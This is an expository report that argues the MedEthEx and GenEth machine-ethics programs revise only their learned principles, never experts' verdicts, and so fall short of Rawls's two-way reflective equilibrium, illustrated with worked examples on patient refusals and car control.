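# One-directional principle revision and two-way reflective equilibrium in machine ethics

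## Verdicts, principles and reflective equilibrium

Machine ethics is the attempt to build computer systems that can make moral decisions or advise the people who make them. To find moral principles for some of these systems, ethicists judge a set of cases and a program searches for a general rule that gives the same answers. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and colleagues built two such systems, MedEthEx, which advises on dilemmas in medical care, and GenEth, which helps ethicists work out rules for other fields. When an expert's new judgment contradicts the rule, these systems change the rule. Their designers describe this as reflective equilibrium, but in the method the philosopher John Rawls gave that name, the judgment may also be revised.

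### An expert against a rule

Suppose a hospital keeps a file of cases in which a patient refused a recommended treatment. In each case an ethicist decided whether staff should accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. After a dozen cases, all her decisions fit the rule that staff should try again if the patient does not understand the choice or is acting under pressure from someone else, and should otherwise accept the refusal.

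Then a woman with a bacterial infection refuses antibiotics. She understands that the infection will probably kill her and that the drugs would almost certainly cure her, and nobody has pressured her either way. The rule implies that staff should accept her decision, but the ethicist thinks they should try again to change her mind.

The rule and the ethicist's judgment contradict each other, so at least one of them must change, but the contradiction alone does not settle which. The hospital could keep the judgment and amend the rule, for example by adding that staff should also try again when a refusal is likely to be fatal. Or it could keep the rule and conclude that the ethicist got this case wrong, perhaps because she was tired or the patient reminded her of a relative.

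In this report, a *verdict* is an expert's judgment about which action is right in one particular case. A *principle* is a general rule that yields verdicts on many cases; in MedEthEx and GenEth it is a set of clauses learned from cases. "Judgment" is a broader term than "verdict" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, people hold moral judgments at every level of generality. The entry describes judgments as the views a person actually holds, and principles as candidate descriptions of that person's outlook. One reason to change a principle is that it describes the outlook inaccurately. People can also come to think that their outlook itself was wrong.

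Changing principles to fit verdicts while the verdicts stay fixed is *one-directional revision*. *Two-way revision* allows either to change.

### Goodman's circle

Rawls took the idea of two-way revision from logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman (1955) asked what justifies an inference. He answered that an inference is valid if it conforms to the rules of inference, and that the rules are in turn justified by the particular inferences people make and accept. If a rule leads to conclusions that nobody will accept, people drop the rule.

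Goodman admitted that this looks circular but held that the circle is virtuous, because rules and inferences are justified together by being brought into agreement. We amend a rule when it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and, in Goodman's words, "an inference is rejected if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend."

He compared the process to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to include the things people call trees and exclude those they refuse to call trees, and it can then settle doubtful cases. Sometimes, though, the definition overrides usage. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, but people now accept a definition of "fish" that excludes them, because it is more useful in theory.

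Goodman's formula leaves open whether to revise the principle or the verdict, because that depends on which one people are less willing to give up. In the hospital case, the ethicist would have to ask whether she is surer of her view about the woman with the infection or of the rule that staff should accept a free and informed refusal.

### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book about the principles by which a society should distribute rights and wealth. The method begins with *considered judgments*, which are moral judgments that a person makes confidently and in conditions where distortion is unlikely. The person must be able to judge well, have the opportunity to do so, and want the right answer. Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the outcome.

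An expert's verdict is not automatically a considered judgment in this sense. Training is relevant to an ethicist's ability to judge, but it does not guarantee that she was calm and had time to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be confidently and grossly wrong.

Rawls called the firmest of these judgments *provisional fixed points*. His examples were the convictions that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust. Any acceptable theory of justice should fit them, but Rawls said that even these judgments are open to revision. People are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there they can let principles guide them.

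The person then goes back and forth between principles and considered judgments, changing one or the other where they conflict, until they agree. Rawls called the result an equilibrium because the principles and judgments now coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles the judgments conform to and where those principles come from. He did not expect it to be permanent, since a new case or argument can upset it.

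Kauppinen and Hirvelä's handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) uses the example of an imaginary person, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She starts with six convictions and two rival principles. One is roughly utilitarian and aims at the greatest total well-being, while the other is close to Rawls's own and gives priority to the least well-off.

Oona first sets aside her belief that the present American economic system is unjust, because she suspects that it comes from envy or from not understanding how the system works. Neither principle fits all five of her remaining beliefs. The utilitarian principle would require her to give up two of them, that hard work deserves a reward and that respect for people limits interference with their economic choices. The Rawlsian principle fits better, and she adopts it after revising both a belief and the principle.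 She now thinks that taxes should pay for education and healthcare, instead of providing a good life for everyone. She also changes the principle so that people may keep what they are entitled to, instead of what they deserve under fair rules.

Oona also believes that nobody is responsible for their choices, which is hard to reconcile with claims about what people deserve. Because she is more confident in her ethical beliefs than in her views on free will, she is willing to revise her views on free will when the two conflict.

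Reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide form:

- In *narrow* reflective equilibrium a person matches principles to initial judgments and makes only minor corrections to the judgments.
- In *wide* reflective equilibrium the person also tests both against rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, including scientific ones.

For the hospital, a narrow equilibrium would be a rule that fits the ethicist's file, perhaps after she revised one or two odd verdicts. A wide one would require her to consider, among other things, the rival rule that staff should accept every informed refusal without a second attempt, the reasons for respecting a patient's choice, and what psychologists know about decisions under severe illness. Rawls thought moral philosophy is concerned with the wide form. He also doubted that anyone could reach it fully, since nobody can examine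 every possible principle and argument, and he compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight initial judgments should keep. Catherine Elgin holds that a person needs a reason to abandon them. Michael DePaul allows for something like a moral conversion, after which few of the original beliefs may survive. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports broad agreement that later judgments can override initial ones.

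Reflective equilibrium allows both particular moral judgments and principles to be revised, unlike theories that exempt one or the other. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium contrasts the method with foundationalism, the view that some beliefs need no support from others. Some foundationalists treat particular moral judgments as fixed, and others treat principles as fixed.

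### Prima facie duties

A rule for cases like the antibiotics refusal needs terms for what is at stake. MedEthEx and GenEth take their terms from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which he set out in *The Right and the Good* (1930) as an alternative to utilitarianism and to Kant's absolute duties.

In Ross's standard example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by missing the appointment. Most people would say that breaking the promise is right. Ross denied that this shows promises matter only for their consequences. He thought the person has a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and that the second is more pressing here. He called each a *prima facie duty*, meaning a feature of an act that would make the act a duty if no other morally important feature counted against it.

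Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty" because it suggests an appearance that closer inspection might dispel, whereas he meant something real. He compared such a duty with gravity, which always tends to move a body in a certain direction, though the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. The promise keeps its force even when the person rightly breaks it, which is why they feel compunction and owe the friend some amends.

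He listed the following duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity, which includes keeping promises and not lying;
- reparation for one's own wrongful acts;
- gratitude for what others have done;
- justice, in the sense of distributing happiness according to merit;
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others;
- self-improvement;
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

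Several duties on the list usually apply at once, and they can point to different actions. Ross offered some guidance on their relative weight. He held that non-maleficence is in general more binding than beneficence. For example, he thought it unjustifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. He also thought that a promise to provide 1,000 units of good to one person is not cancelled by the chance to provide 1,001 units to someone else. A much larger difference might cancel it, but he did not say how much larger.

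Ross did not think that a general answer exists either. He considered the objection that his theory supplies no principle for deciding what to do when duties conflict, and largely accepted it. He replied that his main rivals were no better off, since a utilitarian who values both knowledge and pleasure has to fall back on an opinion about which is the greater good. He held that the general duties are self-evident, but that the judgment that a particular act is right on the whole is only a more or less probable opinion. He compared it to judging a poem, where nobody deduces the overall beauty from a list of merits and defects.

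A person can accept that, but a computer program cannot do much with it. The duties imply that both the woman's decision and her survival matter, but they do not settle what the staff should do. The builders of MedEthEx and GenEth proposed collecting experts' verdicts on conflicts of duty and learning a rule from them. Ross would probably have doubted that such a rule exists. His account also gives neither side of the hospital's dispute any special authority. The ethicist's verdict on a hard case is an opinion, and a rule generalised from such verdicts is neither self-evident nor a consequence of the duties.

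### Learning a rule from examples

Both systems use *inductive logic programming* to find the rule. Ordinary logic programming derives conclusions from facts and rules. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) defines the inductive kind as starting from facts and seeking the rules that best explain them.

The learner receives three things: background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. It has to return a hypothesis H, made up of one or more clauses. Cropper and Dumančić's *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the two conditions that H must meet:

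- H is *complete* if, together with B, it logically implies every example in E⁺.
- H is *consistent* if, together with B, it implies no example in E⁻.

Learning which numbers are even is a simple example. The background knowledge covers zero and the relation "is the next number after". The positive examples are the statements that 0, 2 and 4 are even, and the negative examples are the false statements that 1 and 3 are even. A suitable hypothesis has two clauses: zero is even, and a number is even if it comes two steps after an even number. The learner may have to construct the relation "two steps after", since the background knowledge contains only single steps.

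The hospital file can take the same form. Cases where the ethicist wanted staff to try again are positive examples, and cases where she wanted them to accept the refusal are negative examples. The old rule has two clauses, one for patients who do not understand the choice and one for patients under pressure. The woman with the infection is a new positive example that neither clause covers, so the rule is no longer complete.

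The learner might add a third clause: try again if the refusal will probably be fatal. But suppose the file also includes a man who understood his situation and refused dialysis knowing that he would die, and the ethicist accepted his refusal. The new clause covers him too, so the rule now contradicts the ethicist's verdict. A narrower clause fixes this: try again if the refusal will probably be fatal and the treatment would almost certainly cure the patient. Dialysis does not cure kidney failure, so the narrower clause does not cover the man, and the rule again fits every verdict in the file.

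The learner could never conclude that the ethicist was wrong about the woman, because the two conditions take every example as given. Some programs relax the conditions to cope with noisy data and accept a rule that misses a few examples, but this doesn't give them grounds to call those examples mistaken.

If such a program takes verdicts as its examples, it can resolve the hospital's conflict only by changing the clauses. Does such a procedure model reflective equilibrium, as its designers hold? And could the system ever identify the ethicist's verdict as the likely mistake, so that she could reconsider the case?

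## How MedEthEx and GenEth respond when a verdict conflicts with the principle

MedEthEx advises on nearly the same dilemma as the hospital's, which is whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how the program learned a principle for this dilemma from four verdicts and what happens when a later verdict contradicts it. GenEth gives the ethicist some opportunities to change a verdict, but a conflict with the principle is not one of them.

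### Turning a refusal into numbers

MedEthEx uses three duties: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. They come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which combines three of Ross's duties with a principle of respect for autonomy.

The ethicist rates how far each of the two actions satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to +2. If the treatment would probably prevent severe harm, Try Again scores +2 for harm prevention and Accept scores −2. If the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life somewhat, Try Again scores +1 for benefit and Accept scores −1.

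The autonomy scale has fewer points. Try Again always scores −1, because it challenges the patient's decision without forcing treatment on anyone. Accept scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision requires the patient to understand their condition and the likely consequences of refusing. They must also be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear that will probably pass.

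The *case profile* lists the differences between the two actions' scores. For this dilemma, each profile below gives Try Again's score minus Accept's for harm prevention, benefit and autonomy, in that order. Positive numbers favour trying again, and negative numbers favour accepting the refusal. If Try Again scores (2, 2, −1) and Accept scores (−2, −2, 2), the profile is (4, 4, −3).

Harm prevention and benefit can each differ by 0, 2 or 4. The autonomy difference is −3 for a fully autonomous refusal and −2 for any other. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

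Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases. They took the verdicts from work by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on deciding for others, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus.

| Training case | Profile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. | (4, 4, −3) | Accept |
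| 2. A patient refuses medicine that could only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. | (0, 2, −2) | Accept |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. | (2, 2, −2) | Try Again |
| 4. A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor puts the refusal down to depression. | (0, 4, −2) | Try Again |

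### The four clauses

The program learns when one action is preferable to another. Each verdict gives it a positive example, and swapping the two actions gives it a negative one. In training case 3, Try Again is preferable to Accept, so "Accept is preferable to Try Again" is a negative example.

A clause sets a lower bound for each number in a profile, and it covers a profile if every number is at or above its bound. A clause for training case 3 could start with all three bounds at −4, the lowest possible value. It would then cover every profile, including those of training cases 1 and 2, where the verdict was Accept. Raising the autonomy bound to −2 excludes training case 1, whose profile is (4, 4, −3). Raising the harm bound to 1 excludes training case 2, whose profile is (0, 2, −2), and the reversed profiles of training cases 3 and 4. The benefit bound can stay at −4, where it has no effect.

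MedEthEx learned four clauses, and an action is preferable if any of them covers its profile. The program does not name its clauses, so the labels in the table are descriptive.

| Clause | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | any | any | at least 3 |
| Low stakes | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Harm | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Benefit | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

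The program tests both actions. To test Accept, it reverses the signs of the profile, so that (2, 2, −2) becomes (−2, −2, 2). Only Accept can satisfy the full autonomy clause or the low stakes clause, because the autonomy value for Try Again is never above −2. Only Try Again can satisfy the harm clause or the benefit clause.

Together, the clauses require the worker to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead either to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. This rule also gives a verdict on the 14 cases outside the program's training set. Eight of the twelve bounds are *binding*, meaning they exclude some profiles, and the other four stay at −4.

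Anderson and colleagues considered giving each duty a fixed weight, but found that weights could not express the relationships between the duties. No positive weights h, b and a for harm prevention, benefit and autonomy can produce the verdicts in both training case 1 and training case 3. The verdict in case 3 requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b > a, while the verdict in case 1 requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so a > h + b. Separate clauses can produce both verdicts because the full autonomy clause applies only when the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

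Some clauses cover profiles well beyond those of the cases that produced them. The low stakes clause came from training case 2, where Accept has the profile (0, −2, 2), but its lower bounds are −1, −3 and −1. Anderson and colleagues admit that this is "somewhat speculative", but argue that the program can treat the clause as correct for the extra profiles until there is evidence to the contrary. If one of them proves to be a negative example, the program "will modify the clause to account for it." If a positive example falls outside all the clauses, Anderson and colleagues likewise extend the clauses to include it.

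When a verdict conflicts with the principle, MedEthEx and GenEth revise the principle. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson present this procedure as in the spirit of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but it has no step for reconsidering a verdict. The training set includes only dilemmas on which ethicists agree, so disagreement can keep a case out.

### How GenEth builds a principle

Anderson and colleagues chose MedEthEx's duties and scales in advance. *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) describes a program that starts without either. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions and then adds cases. For each case, the ethicist states which action is right, which features matter, such as harm or benefit, and how strongly each is present. GenEth infers a duty to minimise or maximise each feature and asks the ethicist to confirm it.

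Before it has any cases, GenEth starts with the most general principle possible, under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the principle's lower bounds step by step until the principle no longer covers any negative example. If this also excludes a positive example, GenEth adds a new clause with its bounds at the minimum and raises them until the clause covers at least one remaining positive example and no negative ones. It repeats this until the principle fits every verdict.

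Raising the bounds gradually lets the principle cover cases that the ethicist has not yet judged. Suppose there is one duty, and the right action in the only recorded case does better on it by 2. A rule that required a difference of exactly 2 would fit the verdict but give no answer when the difference was 1. A rule with a lower bound of −1 covers both, but it also covers a tie, where the difference is 0 and neither action is preferable. If ties count as negative examples, the bound must rise to 1. Anderson and Anderson therefore call the principle's answers on untested cases provisional.

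*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) works through an example about a car that can take control from its driver. The table shows how the principle changes as an ethicist enters the first four cases. Each number is how much better or worse the preferable action does than the alternative.

| New case | Verdict | Principle after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. | Do not take control | Autonomy at least −1 |
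| 2. The driver keeps drifting out of the lane, with nothing ahead. | Take control | Lane keeping at least 1; *or* lane keeping at least −1 and autonomy at least −1 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital. | Do not take control | No change |
| 4. The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind. | Take control | Lane keeping at least 1; *or* collision prevention at least 1; *or* lane keeping at least −1, autonomy at least −1 and harm prevention at least −3 |

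The principle learned from case 1 depends only on the driver's autonomy, so it implies that the car in case 2 should leave the drifting driver alone. The ethicist judges that the car should take control. GenEth resolves the contradiction by raising a bound in the existing clause and adding a second clause about lane keeping. In the steps that Anderson and Anderson list, the ethicist supplies the features of the case and their degrees, but no step checks whether the verdict might be wrong.

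Case 4 contradicts the principle in the same way, and GenEth adds a clause about collisions. The ethicist then enters two more cases. In one, the car should take control from a driver who is far over the speed limit, and in the other, from a driver who is about to hit a person. Both cases contradict the principle learned from the first four. The principle learned from all six cases has five clauses. Anderson and Anderson also compared the answers to these cases with those of five ethicists.

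For each new case, GenEth starts again from the most general principle and relearns from all the stored verdicts. The previous principle has no influence on the new one, so it cannot count against a verdict that contradicts it, however many verdicts it fitted.

### Where GenEth lets a verdict change

The ethicist can still change a verdict in GenEth, and three parts of the program bear on this:

- *Contradictory cases.* If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. It asks the user to change one of the verdicts, add a new feature or widen the scale of an existing one.
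- *Implausible verdicts.* GenEth checks that the action the ethicist prefers does better than the alternative on at least one duty. If it does not, GenEth asks the user for more information.
- *Editing.* Users can edit or delete any case at any time. The interface links each case to the clause that covers it, which may help a user to find a case that looks out of place.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the two checks with a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the medicine, and the verdict is to notify. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the verdict is not to notify.

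GenEth first infers from the second verdict that there is a duty to minimise benefit, which the user rejects. Once this is changed to a duty to maximise benefit, not notifying does no better than notifying on any duty, so the verdict fails the plausibility check. GenEth asks the user for a feature that counts in favour of not notifying, and the user adds respect for the patient's autonomy. The user then rates the opening case for autonomy as well, which changes its profile but not its verdict. In this example GenEth does not suggest that the second verdict might be mistaken.

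In a third case, the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and the verdict is to notify. The user initially gives this case the same ratings as the case about comfort, which had the opposite verdict, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The user resolves it by widening the scale for benefit so that relief from debilitating symptoms scores 2 instead of 1. The resulting principle gives the same answers as MedEthEx's.

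In a fourth case, the patient doesn't respond to the reminder. The medicine would again bring only a small benefit, but the verdict is to notify. The profile once more matches that of the case about comfort, so GenEth reports another contradiction. This time the user adds interaction as a feature, with a duty to maximise it.

In both contradictions the user keeps all the verdicts and adds a distinction. The distinctions are sensible, since relief from debilitating symptoms matters more than a little extra comfort, and an unresponsive patient may be in trouble. But a user can nearly always resolve a contradiction this way, because any two real cases differ in some respect. GenEth doesn't require evidence that a new feature matters in other cases before the principle relies on it. After one case with an unresponsive patient, the principle includes a clause under which the system should notify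 the overseer whenever notifying scores at least 1 higher on interaction, regardless of the other duties.

Anderson and Anderson treat contradictions mainly as a way to discover features the ethicist left out. GenEth prompts users for cases that contradict earlier ones, because resolving the contradictions can produce new duties and finer scales.

The hospital ethicist's file would trigger the same check if it included MedEthEx's training case 1 and she rated the woman's refusal of antibiotics as fully autonomous. Both cases would then have the profile (4, 4, −3), but in case 1 the worker should accept the religious patient's refusal. The clause about fatal refusals and near-certain cures doesn't distinguish the cases, because the antibiotic would almost certainly have cured him too. GenEth would prompt the ethicist to reverse one of the verdicts or find another difference. She might say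 that his refusal, unlike the woman's, rests on a long-held conviction.

She could also change a rating. If she decides that the woman is acting on a fear that will pass, the refusal is no longer fully autonomous and the profile becomes (4, 4, −2). MedEthEx's principle then implies Try Again, the ethicist's own verdict, which resolves the conflict without changing the verdict or the principle. This may be an honest correction, but the same expert supplies both the ratings and the verdict when training MedEthEx, so the verdict she wants could influence her ratings.

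GenEth's two checks cover only the cases, not the principle. If a new verdict contradicts the principle but passes both checks, GenEth proceeds directly to learning. The next two examples are hypothetical, and each adds one verdict to MedEthEx's four training cases.

### A verdict that the clauses can absorb

Suppose a patient refuses a vaccine against a mild winter illness because he has heard a false rumour that it is unsafe. The vaccine would probably prevent some harm but would not otherwise improve his life, so the case's profile is (2, 0, −2). The harm clause covers this case, so the principle implies Try Again. The expert's verdict is Accept, because little is at stake.

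The verdict passes GenEth's checks because Accept does better than Try Again on autonomy and no training case has the same profile. The verdict therefore conflicts only with the principle, so the learner has to change the principle's clauses.

The learner must revise the harm clause so that it no longer covers (2, 0, −2) but still covers training case 3, at (2, 2, −2), which means requiring at least 1 on benefit. The principle also needs a clause under which Accept, with profile (−2, 0, 2), is preferable. The low stakes clause does not cover this profile, because it requires at least −1 on harm prevention. Lowering that bound to −2 would make the clause cover (−2, −2, 2), which would imply Accept in training case 3. The learner therefore has to add a fifth clause.

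| Clause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Autonomy at least 3 | No change |
| Low stakes | Harm prevention at least −1, benefit at least −3, autonomy at least −1 | No change |
| Harm | Harm prevention at least 1, autonomy at least −2 | Harm prevention at least 1, benefit at least 1, autonomy at least −2 |
| Benefit | Benefit at least 3, autonomy at least −2 | No change |
| Little benefit lost | None | Benefit at least −1, autonomy at least −1 |
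| Total | 4 clauses, 8 binding bounds | 5 clauses, 11 binding bounds |

The new principle fits all five verdicts, and no principle of this form can fit them with fewer clauses or fewer binding bounds.

The revision also changes the answer to a case the expert has not considered. Suppose the same rumour leads a patient to refuse a vaccine against a disease that would probably do him severe harm. If the ethicist again rates the benefit as 0, the profile is (4, 0, −2). The original principle implied Try Again, but the new one implies Accept because its fifth clause has no harm bound. The five verdicts don't require one, and Anderson and colleagues note that their program favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. A harm bound of −3 would also fit the verdicts. With that bound, the principle would give no answer in this case, because the harm clause now applies only when some benefit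 is also at stake.

The other 16 answers stay the same, but the new principle changes the relative importance of avoiding harm and doing good. Anderson and colleagues took the original principle as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more, because any harm justified a second attempt, whereas a loss of benefit had to be severe. Under the new principle, a severe loss of benefit still justifies a second attempt on its own, but severe harm does not.

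The expert might well withdraw her verdict about the winter vaccine if she knew it had this effect. Neither MedEthEx nor GenEth has a step that would tell her, although the extra clause and the reversed answer could both serve as signs of a mistake.

### A verdict that no set of clauses can fit

Suppose the rumour leads a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. His decision rests on false information, so it is not fully autonomous, and the profile is (4, 4, −2). The principle implies Try Again, but the expert's verdict is Accept.

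This time, changing the clauses cannot resolve the conflict. Any clause that covers training case 3 must have bounds no higher than 2, 2 and −2, so it will also cover (4, 4, −2), which is at least as high on every duty. A principle therefore cannot imply Try Again for the cancer patient without implying it for the patient who refuses the antibiotic. The same reasoning applies to training case 4, at (0, 4, −2).

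The conflict arises because the rule's clauses contain only lower bounds, so an action that is preferable with one profile remains preferable if the profile improves on any duty. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference. In this example, if a worker should try again when a misinformed refusal will shorten a patient's life by a few months, the worker should also try again when an equally misinformed refusal will shorten it by decades. The inference is hard to dispute, provided the three duties include everything that matters.

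The expert could withdraw the new verdict. She could instead keep it and reverse her verdicts in training cases 3 and 4, but then all five verdicts would be Accept and the program would learn to accept every refusal. Her remaining option is to find a relevant feature that the three duties leave out.

Experts' verdicts conflict in this way if a rejected action does at least as well on every duty, compared with its alternative, as a preferred action. If no verdicts conflict, some principle fits them all, because the program can give each preferred action its own clause, with the action's profile as the bounds.

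GenEth's two checks cover special cases of this test. One detects pairs of cases with the same profile and opposite verdicts, where the rejected action in one case does exactly as well on every duty as the preferred action in the other. The other detects implausible verdicts, where the rejected action does at least as well on every duty as the preferred action in the same case.

Neither check flags the verdict on the patient who refuses the antibiotic. The verdict counts as plausible because Accept does better than Try Again on autonomy. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) repeats the definition of a contradiction from their 2013 and 2014 papers, which requires two cases to have the same features to the same degree. No training case has the profile (4, 4, −2), so there is no contradiction.

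GenEth would then start learning. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the program raises bounds and adds clauses until the principle covers every positive example and no negative ones, which is impossible here. To catch the conflict beforehand, it would have to compare profiles duty by duty instead of looking only for identical ones. It could then show the expert her verdicts on the cancer patient and the patient who refused the antibiotic, and ask which she would rather give up.

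## Whether one-directional revision counts as reflective equilibrium

The designers of both systems say they follow Rawls. Anderson and colleagues wrote that their method "essentially adopts" his reflective equilibrium approach, which they described as going back and forth between particular cases and principles. In practice, they test the learned principle on further cases and refine it if it conflicts with ethicists' intuitions. They added that MedEthEx's result "gives credence" to Rawls's method.

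In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson were a little more cautious and called their solution "inspired by" Rawls. They summarised his approach as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisations on further cases, and repeating this to develop a principle that agrees with intuition. Neither account mentions giving up an intuition because it conflicts with a principle.

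Agreement with expert intuition was also one of Anderson and colleagues' four requirements for a good theory, along with consistency, completeness and practicality. Before MedEthEx, they wrote a program called JEREMY, which applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action affects, it multiplies an estimate of pleasure, from −2 to 2, by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and adds up the results. Anderson and colleagues thought that Bentham's theory met the other three requirements but conflicted with expert intuition, because it could permit killing one person to save five.

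A utilitarian could reply that the intuition is wrong. Philosophers call this biting the bullet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as an ordinary move in reflective equilibrium. People can also reject utilitarianism after weighing it against their intuitions, so rejecting it doesn't conflict with Rawls's method. But the four requirements include no way for a theory to correct an intuition.

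### The objection

The case against the designers' claim is a short argument:

1. In reflective equilibrium, a conflict with a principle can be a reason to give up a judgment.
2. MedEthEx and GenEth never treat a conflict with a principle as a reason to give up a verdict.
3. Therefore neither program models reflective equilibrium.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Someone could dispute the claim about Rawls by arguing that the Andersons follow an early version of his method, in which principles have to fit judgments and never the reverse. Someone could also dispute the claim about the programs, because GenEth sometimes invites its user to change a verdict.

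### What Rawls wrote in 1951

Both papers cite Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which does not use the phrase "reflective equilibrium". Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests. He began with competent judges, people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider their opinions, and can imagine other people's interests as their own. He then selected their considered judgments, using conditions that partly match those in *A Theory of Justice*. He also required that other competent judges had decided similar cases the same way.

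The next step is to find an *explication* of these judgments, which is a set of principles such that any competent person applying them to the same cases would reach the same judgments. Rawls held that the only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to find considered judgments on which it gives no answer or the wrong one.

This is close to what MedEthEx's learner does. The two kinds of failure match the learner's two conditions, completeness and consistency. The Andersons' insistence on cases where ethicists agree resembles Rawls's condition that competent judges decide similar cases alike. Rawls also expected explications to cover only limited areas at first, as MedEthEx does with a single dilemma that has 18 possible cases. The Andersons summarize this part of the paper accurately.

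For Rawls, though, explication was only a way of finding principles that were likely to be reasonable. He then gave four tests of whether a principle is justified:

- The principle is part of an explication of the considered judgments of competent judges.
- Competent judges come to accept it after free criticism and open discussion.
- It settles existing disagreements and new, difficult cases in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable.
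- It can "hold its own" against some of their considered judgments, meaning that when they compare the two, they feel that the judgments are mistaken and the principle is not.

Rawls's example for the last test concerns blame. People often condemn others for their characters, even though many accept the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for traits they could not have chosen to change. Rawls said that people shown this conflict will often decide on reflection that their judgment was incorrect and keep the rule. He thought it desirable, but not essential, to find a reason for the error, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias.

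The text that the Andersons cite already includes revision in the opposite direction. Rawls wrote that considered judgments are the most likely to reveal people's sense of right and wrong, but that they may still contain confusions. He thought the best way to find these confusions is to compare the judgments with principles that have passed the other three tests. Later in the paper, he applied the same idea to particular decisions, arguing that showing a decision conflicts with a principle that has passed the tests gives a reason to think the decision unjust.

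The expert in the earlier example wants staff to accept a patient's refusal of an antibiotic, though the refusal is based on a false rumour and the drug would almost certainly save the patient's life. MedEthEx's principle implies that staff should try again. Under Rawls's last test, someone would show her the principle and ask whether it or her verdict now seems wrong. If she decided her verdict was wrong, that would count in favour of the principle. MedEthEx, however, can treat the conflict only as evidence against the principle.

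Rawls's procedure offers the Andersons a partial defence. He used the last test only on principles that had already passed the others, so a principle the program has learned from four verdicts may not yet be grounds for questioning a fifth. Revising the principle to fit the verdict is then a reasonable policy for an early stage, but neither program has a later stage with a different policy.

The programs are not as close to the early Rawls as the word "induction" might suggest. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila (2013), in *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls*, trace his method to the inductive logic of the time and say that he repeated its chief features almost unchanged in the 1951 paper. That inductive logic is the study of how strongly evidence supports a proposition, and it differs from inductive logic programming. Even in his comparison with inductive logic, Rawls asked how well principles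 of evidence hold up against settled but anomalous ways of judging evidence.

### Revising judgments in 1971 and 1974

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999, the revised edition of the 1971 book) gives the revision of judgments a more central place. Rawls derived principles of justice from an "initial situation", an imagined position of equality in which people choose the principles for their society. If the principles conflict with our considered judgments, he wrote, "we have a choice". We can change the description of the initial situation, which may change the principles, or we can revise the judgments, which he called "withdrawing our judgments and conforming them to principle".

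Rawls explains why this choice is necessary in a later section, where he says he follows the general point of view of the 1951 paper. Even considered judgments made in good conditions are likely to contain irregularities and distortions, so a person who sees an appealing account of their own sense of justice may change some judgments to fit it. They are especially likely to do so if they can explain what led them astray and can accept the answer the account gives.

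Rawls concluded that the best account of someone's sense of justice is the one that fits their judgments in reflective equilibrium, after they have compared several theories and either revised their judgments or kept them. He distinguished this from an account that fits the judgments they held before they examined any theory. MedEthEx's principle is an account of that second kind, because the program fits the verdicts exactly as it receives them.

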